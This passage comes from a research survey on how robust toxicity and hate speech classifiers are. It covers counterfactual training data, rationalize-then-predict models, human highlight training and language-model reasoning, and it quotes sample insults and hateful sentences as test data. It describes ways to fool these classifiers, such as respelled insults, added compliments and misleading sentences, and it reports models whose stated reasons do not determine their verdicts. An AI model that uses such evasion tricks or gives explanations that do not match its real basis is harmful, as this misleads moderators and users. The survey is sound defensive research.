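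Even recent models can generate toxic text that lacks variety. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had versions of Llama 3 and Qwen turn neutral sentences into toxic ones, and used the pairs to train models that rewrite toxic text politely. The rewriting models did up to 30 per cent worse than models trained on human data, because the generators kept using the same few insults. The experiment didn't involve classifiers, but a classifier trained on such pairs would be exposed to the same limited vocabulary.

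### Edits that the training did not include

Training on one kind of edit may not help with another. Kaushik and colleagues showed this in a task where BERT had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Some workers edited only the first sentence of each pair and others only the second. After training on first-sentence edits, BERT got 66.3 per cent of such edits right but only 50.1 per cent of second-sentence edits. BERT trained on half as many pairs, all unedited, got 59.5 per cent of second-sentence edits right, so training on first-sentence edits had made it worse at them. With both kinds in the training data, it scored 64.6 per cent on first-sentence edits and 67.8 per cent on second-sentence edits.

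Adversarial training has the same limit. The tweet classifier that resisted ToxicTrap had not trained on ToxicTrap's examples, but it had trained on five very similar attacks. Training on too narrow a set of examples can also teach a model to flag anything unusual, as happened with GPT-4o-mini and the disguised Chinese insults.

Counterfactually augmented data also lacks examples of the edits an attacker makes, because its edits change the correct label while an attacker's preserve it. The pair about idiots and dentists teaches a classifier that "idiots" matters, but not that "idi0ts" means the same. Training on this pair might even make the respelling more effective, because the classifier then relies less on the rest of the sentence. Neither Samory and colleagues nor the two later studies led by Sen tested this by running an automated attack on the retrained classifiers.

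## Does it help to make the classifier select its evidence first?

Adding a compliment to an insult, as in "My neighbours are idiots. What a lovely garden!", may lower the toxicity score. A rationalize-then-predict model could prevent this. One part of the model selects the words that matter, called the extractive rationale, and another part classifies the text using only those words.

### Selecting, then deciding

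The rationalizer, the part that selects the evidence, scores every word in the text x and turns the scores into a mask z, a list with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. The predictor then receives only z ⊙ x, the text without the words marked 0. Researchers usually train both parts together, giving them only the correct verdict for each training text. If a selection leads to a wrong verdict, training adjusts both the choice of words and the way the predictor interprets them. If people have highlighted the important words in the training texts, researchers can also train the rationalizer to select those words.

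Suppose a rationalizer always selects the two words with the highest scores. In the comment about the neighbours, it gives "idiots" an invented score of 0.9, "neighbours" 0.6, "lovely" 0.3 and every other word less. The mask for the eight words is

z = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

and the predictor receives "neighbours idiots". It would have received the same two words without the compliment, so the verdict can't change.

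Now suppose the rationalizer has learned that "lovely" is a strong sign of a harmless comment and gives it 0.8. The predictor receives "idiots lovely", which might pass for affectionate teasing, and the toxicity score may fall below the threshold. "Lovely" has also replaced "neighbours" in the selection, so the predictor has no information about whom the comment insults.

### Added text in five other tasks

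Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested the design on five tasks, none of which involves toxicity:

- FEVER: decide whether a passage supports a claim.
- MultiRC: decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct.
- SQuAD: find the answer to a question in a passage.
- Beer: decide whether a review is favourable about a beer's appearance.
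- Hotel: decide whether a review is favourable about a hotel's cleanliness.

For the reviews, the rationalizer selects individual words. For the other tasks, it selects whole sentences.

The researchers added text to the beginning or end of each passage or review without changing the correct answer. They tried random words, a random Wikipedia sentence, and a sentence written to mislead the model. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the misleading sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." For a favourable beer review, it was "The tea looks horrible."

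Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points. The table shows each model's score, in per cent, with and without the misleading sentences. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks. All the models use BERT. VIB and SPECTRA are rationalize-then-predict models that compute their masks in different ways. The last column shows a version of VIB that was also trained on evidence chosen by people or, for SQuAD, on the sentence containing the answer.

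| Task | Full-text model | VIB | SPECTRA | VIB with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 | – |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 | – |

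Chen and colleagues' summary says that rationale models lost less than 10 per cent in many cases, while full-text models lost 11 to 27 per cent. Their table shows a wider range for the basic full-text model, from 7.7 to 34.3 points. VIB and SPECTRA lost less than that model on every task except Hotel.

A model that loses fewer points under attack doesn't always end up with a higher score. On SQuAD, VIB lost 20.6 points and the full-text model 28.1, but the full-text model still scored higher because it had started 10 points ahead. On MultiRC, all the models in the table finished within a point of each other. On FEVER, SPECTRA finished slightly below the full-text model. Selecting evidence first clearly helped under attack only on Beer and, for VIB, on FEVER. On Beer, the full-text model fell to 59.5 per cent, worse than always giving the more common answer, while VIB and SPECTRA stayed close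 to 90.

### When the rationalizer selects the wrong words

To see whether the rationalizers left out the added text, Chen and colleagues calculated an attack capture rate. If a is the text added to a passage, x′ the passage after the addition, z the mask and N the number of passages in the test set, then

attack capture rate = (1/N) · Σ |a ∩ (z ⊙ x′)| / |a|

The fraction is the share of a passage's added words that the rationalizer selected, and the formula averages this share over all passages. If the added text is "What a lovely garden" and the rationalizer selects only "lovely", the share is 25 per cent. A rationalizer that never selects added words has a rate of 0.

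A rationalizer with a low capture rate can still be fooled. On Hotel, VIB selected only 18.4 per cent of the added words, yet its accuracy fell by almost 35 points because of which words it selected. When the added sentence said that a car was "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for "old" and "new". "Dirty" reveals what a guest thought of a hotel room, and if the rationalizer leaves out "car", the predictor can't tell that the word describes something else. On Beer, VIB selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5 per cent of the time.

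Beer and Hotel are the tasks most like toxicity classification, because in both the model judges a text's tone from individual words, but they had opposite results. Selecting evidence first could therefore help or hurt a toxicity classifier, depending on whether its rationalizer treats the added words as evidence. It might help, because particular words often make a comment toxic but seldom make one harmless, so a rationalizer could select only signs of toxicity and leave out "lovely". However, training on verdicts alone doesn't enforce such a rule, because friendly words do help to predict that a comment is harmless.

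The position of the added sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first. Chen and colleagues suspect that the rationalizer had learned from the training data to favor certain positions. The figures in the table average the two positions, so they understate how much an attacker could lower VIB's scores by always putting the sentence first.

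Training on human rationales made scores fall further under attack, by 4 to 10 points according to the paper's summary and by 3 to 9 according to its table. But the two versions of VIB scored almost the same under attack, because human rationales had improved performance on ordinary text and the attack removed that improvement. On MultiRC, the version trained on human rationales agreed more closely with people about which sentences were real evidence, but it also selected the misleading sentence 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.8 per cent for the version without. This may be because the misleading sentences were written to resemble evidence, so a rationalizer that is better at recognising evidence is also more likely to select them.

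Chen and colleagues improved robustness by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and training the rationalizer not to select them. On FEVER, this reduced the drop in score under attack from 8.8 to 3.9 points for VIB with human rationales, which is the gain of up to 4.9 points that the paper reports. VIB without human rationales did even better, scoring 87.0 per cent under attack and 87.6 per cent without it. When the misleading sentence came first, this model selected it in 9 per cent of cases, down from 56 per cent without the added training sentences.

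The training sentences were merely irrelevant, but the benefit extended to the misleading sentences used in testing. However, the researchers tried the method only on FEVER and MultiRC, where the rationalizer selects whole sentences. It might not stop a rationalizer that selects words from choosing "dirty".

### Edits to the evidence itself

Chen and colleagues tested only added text because a rationalizer can only leave out parts of the input. They excluded counterfactual edits, which change the evidence itself, because the predictor might misinterpret the edited words even if the rationalizer selected them. They also excluded attacks that use a model's internals, which they expected to break every model. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a rationalizer would defend against an attacker who adapts to it or tries to corrupt its selection.

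The argument about counterfactual edits also applies to most disguised abuse. In "My neighbours are idi0ts", leaving out "idi0ts" removes the insult, and selecting it gives the predictor a word it may not recognise. The same is true if the writer replaces "idiots" with a rare synonym. Selection could make these attacks more effective, because the predictor has fewer other words to use.

Selection should help more when the edit changes a word outside the evidence. In Furniturewala and Zubiaga's example, where "terms" replaced "observations", a predictor that received only "imbeciles" would have classified both versions the same way, provided the rationalizer still selected only that word after the edit.

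Negation is harder for a rationalizer to handle. "No Muslim deserves to die" is harmless, but a rationalizer that selects only "Muslim deserves to die" reverses its meaning. It would have to select "No" as well, a short, common word that is unimportant in most sentences. Even then, the predictor would have to account for how "No" changes the meaning of the other words, which most of the older classifiers tested on HateCheck did not do. Counter-speech that quotes hate speech poses a similar problem, because the rationalizer has to select the words that condemn the quotation as well as the quotation itself.

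Whether a rationalizer should select an identity term as evidence depends on the sentence. Leaving out "gay" would prevent a false alarm on "My neighbours are gay dentists", but in "I hate gay people" it would remove the mention of the group that makes the sentence hate speech. If most training comments containing "gay" are toxic, a rationalizer may well select the word in both sentences.

To handle misspellings, a predictor must be able to interpret unfamiliar words. The classifier in *SWE2* (Mou, Ye and Lee, 2020) first looks for the most emotionally charged word in a message or, failing that, one spelt much like a known hate word. It then analyses that word's letters and pronunciation. Unlike a rationalize-then-predict model, it also uses the rest of the message. When the researchers misspelt the key word in half of the messages, accuracy fell only from 97.5 to 96.7 per cent. They didn't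 search for misspellings that fooled this classifier, so the test was much easier than an attack like ToxicTrap.

### Human highlights in hate speech classifiers

Research on toxicity itself has mostly used rationales in a milder way. The classifier still sees the whole text, but training encourages it to give more weight to the words that people consider important. The data usually comes from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Workers also highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label, between five and six per post on average.

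Mathew and colleagues trained BERT to match its attention weights to these highlights by minimising

total loss = classification loss + λ · attention loss

where the attention loss measures how far the weights are from the highlights, and λ sets how much this counts.

Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, used the same highlights to train BERT on a preliminary task called masked rationale prediction. BERT received each post and half of the information about which words people had highlighted, and had to predict the other half. This was meant to teach it to judge from context whether a word is abusive. The researchers then trained it on the labels in the ordinary way, without any highlights.

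Both teams measured bias with AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic post higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. For each of ten groups, they calculated three versions:

- Same group: both posts mention the group.
- False alarms: only the normal post mentions it. A low figure means that the classifier tends to confuse harmless mentions of the group with abuse.
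- Misses: only the toxic post mentions it. A low figure means that the classifier tends to overlook abuse of the group.

They combined the ten results, m₁ to m₁₀, into one score:

M = ( (m₁⁻⁵ + … + m₁₀⁻⁵) / 10 )^(−1/5)

This gives extra weight to the groups for which the classifier does worst. If nine groups have an AUC of 0.80 and one has 0.60, M is 0.76, while the ordinary average is 0.78.

The table shows the results in per cent. Kim and colleagues included a control model that was first trained on a different task, predicting hidden words in the same posts without using any highlights.

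| Classifier | Accuracy | Same group | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.0 | 76.2 | 70.9 | 75.7 |
| BERT, attention trained on highlights | 69.8 | 80.7 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| BERT, hidden words, no highlights | 70.0 | 79.0 | 67.7 | 80.9 |
| BERT, masked rationale prediction | 70.4 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 85.4 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The largest difference was 1.4 points on a test set of about 2,000 posts, which could be chance. The bias scores improved more, but on the same-group and miss scores, the control produced about half the gain that masked rationale prediction did. That half probably came from extra training on the posts.

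The highlights made the clearest difference to false alarms, where masked rationale prediction did 7.1 points better than the control, and the control did worse than plain BERT. Kennedy and colleagues' training on explanations had a similar effect.

The benefit isn't consistent across models. Mathew and colleagues also trained an older kind of network on the highlights, and its false-alarm score worsened, falling from 66.2 to 63.6 per cent, although they write that every bias measure improved. It's also unclear whether BERT improved because it relied on the right words. After training on the highlights, its attention matched them less well than before, with F1 falling from 0.497 to 0.411.

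These results also depend heavily on one dataset, HateXplain, which *X-MuTeST* (2026) describes as still one of the few English hate speech datasets with human rationales. Its annotators often disagreed. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) puts their agreement at 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mathew and colleagues found the posts by searching for listed words, and three terms, two of them slurs, appear in 30 per cent of the hateful posts, so the highlights teach a classifier more about open abuse than about implicit hate.

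### Does matching the highlights make a classifier harder to fool?

A classifier can match human highlights much more closely without treating groups more fairly. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one of BERT's attention heads on the HateXplain highlights. As they increased the weight of this training from zero, the score for overlap with the highlights rose from 0.019 to 0.572, but the same-group AUC stayed between 71 and 72 per cent. Plain BERT has a higher AUC in the table, 76.2 per cent, but the highlights can't have caused the difference, because the AUC was about as low when their weight was zero.

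One reason may be that training a single head leaves BERT's other heads free to carry information about any word. Another is that a classifier can find the evidence without understanding it, a problem Chen and colleagues raised. Eilertsen and colleagues give the example of a hateful post that compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. After training, the head concentrated on the words people had highlighted, and the probability assigned to "hate speech" rose from 7 to 39 per cent, but the classifier still labelled the post merely offensive.

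The closest thing to a robustness test comes from tasks other than toxicity detection. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained models on human rationales and tested them on film reviews that people had edited to change the meaning. A model passed on a review only if it classified the original and every edited version correctly. The pass rate was 73.9 per cent without rationales and ranged from 29.3 to 81.8 per cent with them, depending on how the researchers identified the words the model relied on and how they compared these with the words people chose. The better methods therefore helped with label-changing edits, which Chen and colleagues had left out. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the pass rate was 16.8 per cent without rationales and between 12.0 and 19.3 per cent with them. For hate speech, *ER-TEST* tested models only on posts from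 other datasets, not on edited posts.

No known study has used edited text to attack a toxicity classifier trained on human rationales. Kim and colleagues call their model robust, but they mean that it is less biased and easier to explain. Eilertsen and colleagues checked robustness by varying the weight of the rationale training, not by editing the posts. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports higher accuracy than BERT and RoBERTa and a closer match with human highlights, but neither result measures resistance to attack. Running ToxicTrap on BERT with and without masked rationale prediction would be a straightforward first test, since the posts, the highlights and the attack method are published.

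## Do written reasons make a language model's verdict more robust?

An extractive rationale contains only words copied from the text, whereas a written rationale can also explain what they mean. Given "My neighbours are idi0ts", a language model might write that "idi0ts" is a disguised spelling of "idiots" and that the comment therefore insults the neighbours. If its verdict follows from that explanation, the disguise doesn't prevent it from recognising the insult. But the model could instead be reacting to familiar words, as simpler classifiers do, and writing a plausible explanation that doesn't influence the verdict.

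Researchers have put human explanations into language models' prompts, asked the models to reason before giving a verdict, and trained smaller models on explanations from larger ones. Most of these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary text or on unfamiliar datasets. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) also edited the texts and compared the same models with and without reasoning.

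### Explanations in the prompt

*Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* (Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the related text-davinci-003 and the much smaller open model Flan-T5-large. The texts came from HateXplain, Latent Hatred and ToxicSpans, a set of online comments in which people had marked the toxic passages.

In one condition, the model had to give an explanation along with its label. In another, the prompt contained a human explanation. For HateXplain and ToxicSpans, this was the list of words people had highlighted, and for Latent Hatred it was the statement of the implied meaning. The table shows F1, averaged over the labels.

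| Dataset | Model | Label only | Model also explains | Human explanation in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HateXplain | text-davinci-003 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| HateXplain | Flan-T5 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Latent Hatred | GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Latent Hatred | text-davinci-003 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Latent Hatred | Flan-T5 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
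| ToxicSpans | GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ToxicSpans | text-davinci-003 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ToxicSpans | Flan-T5 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

According to the paper's summary, explanations improved performance by roughly 10 to 20 per cent on average. But across the nine comparisons in the table, the average gain was about 3 per cent when the model wrote the explanation and 5 per cent when the prompt supplied one. When the models had to write explanations, Flan-T5 improved only on ToxicSpans and text-davinci-003 only on Latent Hatred, and each got worse on the other two datasets.

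The human explanations could also give the answer away. Harmless posts had no highlighted words, so the researchers inserted the whole post instead. A model could therefore have identified the harmless posts in HateXplain and ToxicSpans from the length of the "explanation", which matched that of the post. The low scores suggest that the models mostly didn't use this clue. In any case, a website can't use this method on new comments, because nobody has explained them yet when the classifier has to decide.

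The same problem affects the paper's largest gains, which came from telling the model which group a post targeted. This raised F1 on HateXplain from 0.39 to 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.45 to 0.57 for text-davinci-003, though it fell slightly for Flan-T5. In Latent Hatred, the researchers listed the target of every harmless post as "none", which practically reveals the label. When the models had to name the group themselves, F1 on HateXplain rose by 28 per cent for GPT-3.5 but fell by 16 per cent for text-davinci-003 and 12 per cent for Flan-T5.

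Roy and colleagues also examined posts that all three models had misclassified and explained poorly. The models missed abusive posts that contained negations or unfamiliar slurs, and flagged harmless posts that contained words such as "racist" or "antifa". Having to explain the label evidently didn't stop them from relying on such words. Roy and colleagues call these weaknesses attack points, but they didn't edit any posts to test how easily someone could exploit them.

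### Reasoning before the verdict

In *HARE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to classify posts from Social Bias Frames and Latent Hatred, with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, accuracy hardly changed on Latent Hatred, from 73.6 to 74.0 per cent, but fell on Social Bias Frames, from 80.1 to 73.5 per cent.

The paper doesn't say which kind of error became more common, but its figures for accuracy and F1 are enough to work it out. If A is accuracy, F is F1 for the offensive posts, and H is the share of all posts that the model correctly flags, then

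H = F · (1 − A) / (2 · (1 − F))

For GPT-3.5 on Social Bias Frames, H rises from 0.447 without reasoning to 0.501 with it, so reasoning helped the model catch about 5 more offensive posts in every 100 posts. Since accuracy fell by almost 7 points, it must also have wrongly flagged about 12 more harmless ones. GPT-3.5 flagged more posts of both kinds perhaps because the prompt told it to determine whether the post was offensive "and explain why", which invites a search for something offensive.

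Nghiem and Daumé (2024), in *HateCOT*, also found that the effect depended on the dataset. They asked the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 to write an explanation before the label. This improved the models' F1 on HateCheck and HateXplain but lowered it on Latent Hatred, where the hate is mostly implicit. Two smaller models couldn't follow the instruction to explain.

### Training a smaller model on explanations

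Yang, Kim and colleagues thought that the human explanations in existing datasets skipped too many steps to be useful for training. Social Bias Frames includes a joke about the writer's "dark" humour, which "picks cotton". The human explanation is that the joke implies black people are slaves. It leaves out that "dark" refers to black people and that the cotton alludes to slavery in the United States. A model that doesn't already make these connections can hardly learn them from this explanation.

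The researchers had GPT-3.5 write the missing steps. In one version, it explained each post freely. In the other, the prompt included human annotations of the target group and implied meaning, and GPT-3.5 had to connect the post to them. If GPT-3.5 reached the wrong verdict, the researchers discarded its explanation and kept only the correct label. They then trained several smaller models to produce the label and then the explanation.

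The table shows the accuracy of Flan-T5-large in per cent. The last two columns show how the version trained on Social Bias Frames did on two datasets it wasn't trained on. One of these is DynaHate, which includes many texts that people wrote to fool earlier classifiers.

| Training data | Social Bias Frames | Latent Hatred | HateXplain, unseen | DynaHate, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.7 | 78.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
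| Labels and human annotations | 83.5 | 80.1 | 68.8 | 64.7 |
| Labels and free explanations | 85.2 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| Labels and guided explanations | 84.9 | 81.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |

GPT-3.5's explanations helped on all four datasets, and the gains over training on labels alone were largest on the unseen ones. By the formula above, the model trained on guided explanations wrongly flagged about 6 fewer harmless posts in every 100 HateXplain posts and caught slightly more abusive ones. On DynaHate, the model trained on free explanations caught about 11 more hateful texts in every 100 texts but wrongly flagged about 8 more harmless ones. The model trained on guided explanations caught about 8 more hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 3 more harmless ones. From the model's mistakes, Yang, Kim and colleagues noticed that it had become more sensitive to potentially harmful words, which fits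 the extra false alarms on DynaHate.

The trained models give their verdict before their explanation, so the explanation can't influence the verdict. Any benefit must come from what the model learned during training. If someone respells an insult, the model chooses a label without first working out in writing what the word means.

The models trained on explanations may also have benefited from repetition. The researchers collected four explanations for each post in Social Bias Frames and eight for each post in Latent Hatred, so these models presumably saw each post and its label more often than the model trained on labels alone. Casula and Tonelli found that simply repeating training texts could improve a classifier. *HARE* reports no control with repeated posts and labels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

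Nghiem and Daumé applied the idea on a larger scale. They took 52,137 texts from eight datasets, including Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen, and had GPT-3.5 explain each text's known label using human annotations and the dataset's definition of that label. Unlike the models in *HARE*, the models they trained wrote the explanation before the label. They tested these models on HateCheck, HateXplain and Latent Hatred without further training.

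F1 rose by 23.9 per cent on HateCheck, 25.6 per cent on HateXplain and 10 per cent on Latent Hatred for the smaller version of Llama 2, and by 27.9, 118.5 and 10.2 per cent for the larger version. Models with 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters learned to write explanations, but their classification didn't improve and often got worse.

The gain of 118.5 per cent reflects the untrained model's low starting score more than the value of the explanations. After further training on HateXplain, the same model reached an F1 of 0.64, so its starting score must have been below about 0.3, roughly what guessing among the three labels would achieve.

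These gains could come from the explanations, the 52,137 labelled texts that came with them, or both. The main results compare the trained models only with untrained ones, not with a model trained on the same texts and labels without explanations. The balance of labels had a large effect. In preliminary tests with the smaller Llama 2, F1 on HateCheck was 0.879 when the training data contained equal numbers of neutral and offensive texts, and 0.574 when it contained four offensive texts for every neutral one. Increasing the number of explanations per text from one to three raised average F1 only from 0.627 to 0.646, and adding a fourth lowered it to 0.618.

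A little training on the target dataset helped considerably. With 256 examples per label, the larger Llama 2 scored 0.66 on Latent Hatred, slightly above the 0.64 of a version trained without explanations on about 15 times as much data. It scored lower than the version trained on all the data on HateCheck (0.95 against 0.99) and HateXplain (0.64 against 0.72).

HateCheck contains pairs of almost identical texts, so it could test whether the models respond correctly to an edit. But Nghiem and Daumé report only one overall score, which could rise even if the models still misclassified negated hate or counter-speech.

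### Removing and adding swear words

Ye and colleagues designed their experiment to find out whether language models treat profanity as a sign of hate. They divided HateCheck's texts according to whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity, then edited them in three ways:

- Masking replaces a swear word with a meaningless placeholder.
- Tagging replaces it with a label that says only that a profane word stood there.
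- Insertion adds a general swear word to the end of a text that had none.

Adding a swear word such as "damn" to "That was a good goal", or removing it, doesn't make the sentence hateful, so a robust model should keep its verdict.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 14B, where 8B means 8 billion parameters. Each model answered once with only a label and once after writing two or three sentences of reasoning. The researchers compared these models with Perspective and Llama Guard 3.

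Masking made every system miss more hateful texts, especially Perspective. But it also made the systems much more accurate on harmless texts, often almost perfect, which shows that the swear words had been causing the false alarms. Tagging reduced accuracy on hateful texts much less than masking did, so the models seem to respond more to the presence of profanity than to particular words. Inserting a swear word hardly affected the language models' verdicts on hateful texts but caused many false alarms on harmless ones.

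Reasoning reduced these false alarms in the two larger models and often increased them in the two smaller ones. It also helped the models recognise hateful texts after masking, but it lowered accuracy on unedited harmless texts with profanity. The paper's introduction says that reasoning often makes models more sensitive to profanity, while its conclusion says that reasoning mainly reduces profanity-related errors in larger models and may increase them in smaller ones. The detailed results fit the conclusion better.

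The prompt may have caused part of the effect, because it told the models to check "whether the text contains profanity or offensive language" before deciding whether the text was hateful. Every model that reasoned therefore began by checking for a feature that should not have affected the verdict. Larger models may simply be better at disregarding it. Asking first whom the text attacks might have produced fewer false alarms, but the researchers tested only one reasoning prompt.

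The masking results for hateful texts are also hard to interpret. These texts apparently included HateCheck's examples with slurs, and a slur may be the only word that identifies the group. Masking it may leave a sentence that is no longer recognisably hateful. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking can change the label of some texts, so some of the answers counted as errors were correct.

### More reasoning, or a different threshold?

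The paper presents its HateCheck results only as charts, but it gives exact figures for REACT, a collection of texts in several languages, including Russian and Ukrainian, with separate labels for hate and profanity. The researchers didn't edit these texts, but the figures show how reasoning affected each kind of error. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without reasoning and then with it, for models given no examples in the prompt.

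| Model | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, with profanity | Harmless, with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 → 69 | 81 → 89 | 92 → 83 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64 → 65 | 80 → 85 | 88 → 78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77 → 53 | 96 → 73 | 83 → 89 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74 → 68 | 90 → 87 | 77 → 79 |

With reasoning, the two smaller models caught more hate but also wrongly flagged more harmless profanity, while the two larger models did less of both. Reasoning seems to have changed how readily each model flagged a text more than it changed the model's ability to tell hate from swearing. With reasoning, Gemma wrongly flagged 6 fewer of every 100 harmless texts with profanity, but missed 24 more of every 100 hateful texts without profanity.

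Size may not be the cause of the difference. When the prompt also contained a few labelled examples, reasoning made all four models miss more hate, while accuracy on harmless profanity rose slightly in both smaller models. All four are small by current standards and come from three families, so they give little basis for predicting how a much larger model would behave.

According to Ye and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 was more robust than the general-purpose models. It was the most accurate system on harmless texts after a swear word was added, and masking changed its verdicts on harmless texts less than any other system's. But the charts rank the systems by how much their accuracy changed, and Llama Guard 3 is near the middle for both masked hateful texts and harmless texts with an added swear word. On REACT, it classified only 77 per cent of harmless texts with profanity correctly, compared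 with 92 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Its advantage may therefore be limited to texts like those in HateCheck.

### Do the stated reasons support the verdict?

A model's reasons can make its verdict more robust only if the verdict depends on them. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent four models were with reasons they had already given. The models were Ministral-8B and three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the texts came from five datasets, including Civil Comments, HateXplain and ToxiGen.

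Each model first decided whether a text was toxic and listed its reasons. For "My neighbours are idiots", the reasons might be that the comment insults the neighbours' intelligence and that it generalises about them. The researchers then showed the model its list and asked whether it needed more reasons to justify the verdict. Finally, if the verdict was "toxic", they asked whether each reason was enough on its own. If it was "not toxic", they removed each reason in turn and asked whether the others were still enough.

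The largest Llama confirmed its complete list of reasons in more than 90 per cent of cases. The 8-billion-parameter Llama labelled its list sufficient for 40 to 60 per cent of the texts, depending on the dataset, but added more reasons at least 80 per cent of the time. Ministral labelled its list sufficient only three times across all the datasets. Ministral and the smallest Llama often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

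The questions about single reasons produced worse results. To score the answers for toxic texts, Mothilal and colleagues first measured the model's confidence in its answer:

C = p₁^s₁ · p₂^s₂ · … · pₙ^sₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model assigned to the successive words or word fragments of its answer, and s₁ to sₙ are their shares of the meaning, which add up to 1. An unimportant word therefore has little effect on C. The score for a reason is

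sufficiency = w · C · (1 − I)

The weight w is 1 if the model rates the reason as enough, 0.5 if it is unsure and 0.1 if it rates the reason as not enough. I is high if the model then adds confident reasons that differ from the original ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 0.61 for the decision itself, w · C, and 0.43 for I, which gives a sufficiency of about 0.35. It often rated one reason as enough and then added more. The largest Llama averaged only about 0.10, mostly because it rated single reasons as not enough, and the remaining two models averaged about 0.04.

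A model can score low on this test without reasoning poorly. The test assumes that any single reason for calling a text toxic should be enough, but a model may list weak reasons alongside strong ones. "It generalises about the neighbours" would hardly make a comment toxic by itself, so the largest Llama may have been right to reject some of its reasons. The smaller models' irrelevant answers could also show that they had trouble with a complicated prompt. Mothilal and colleagues had no human judgements to check their scores against. Their results do make it doubtful that smaller models derive their verdicts from the reasons they list. But the researchers didn't edit the texts, so the results don't show how often an edit would change those verdicts.

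Another approach is to build the system so that the verdict has to follow from the reasons. *xList-Hate* (2026) divides the definition of hate speech into simple questions. A language model answers each separately, and a decision tree, a fixed sequence of yes-or-no tests, turns the answers into a verdict. Across datasets, this method did consistently better than asking the model for a verdict directly, though it didn't always beat classifiers trained on labelled examples. It requires several model calls for every text. The experiments tested the method on unfamiliar datasets but not on edited text, and an attacker could still change the verdict by making the model answer one important question wrongly.

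*HateXScore* (2026) offers a way to check a model's explanation after the verdict. It accepts a "hateful" verdict as consistent only if the explanation identifies the right target group and quotes a passage that strongly affects the verdict. This could expose a model that quotes one passage when its verdict depends on another. A "not hateful" verdict is consistent only if the explanation quotes no such passage and identifies no target group. That rule seems too strict for counter-speech and negation, since a good explanation of why "No Muslim deserves to die" is harmless would have to mention Muslims.

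### Reasons from current models

Wang and Song's experiment from September 2026 compared newer models' explanations when only the group in a sentence changed. Three of their four models, DeepSeek, GLM and Hy4, missed hateful statements about women that they caught when the same sentence was about other groups. The models wrote that the text did not target a group, or that it was personal, in 56 to 73 per cent of their explanations for these misses, but in at most 7 per cent of their explanations for the correctly classified versions about other groups.

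For example, DeepSeek labelled "I have so much disdain for these women" as harmless, and its stated reason was that the sentence didn't target a protected characteristic. It labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful, and the stated reason was that it targeted a protected group. Each reason agrees with its verdict, so a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two.

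Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic changed neither the verdicts nor the explanations much. With the definition, DeepSeek missed nine of the hateful statements about women and still described eight of them as personal or not aimed at the group. Hy4 missed 27 and described 20 of them this way.

A model can also state the decisive fact and still reach the wrong verdict. MiniMax wrongly flagged some counter-speech even while noting in its explanation that the hateful phrase was a quotation. It reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84 per cent of its errors, so its stated confidence gave little warning of them.

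These explanations can't show whether reasoning before choosing a label would have helped. Wang and Song prompted the models to give the label before the reason and left each model's reasoning settings at their defaults, so some models may have reasoned internally before answering. Running the same models on the same edited texts with reasoning switched on and off would test this more directly, but no such published comparison is known for current reasoning models.

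## Does background knowledge about the world help?

A classifier may miss what a post implies if it lacks the background, as with the tweet about Charlottesville. Researchers have supplied such background from four main sources:

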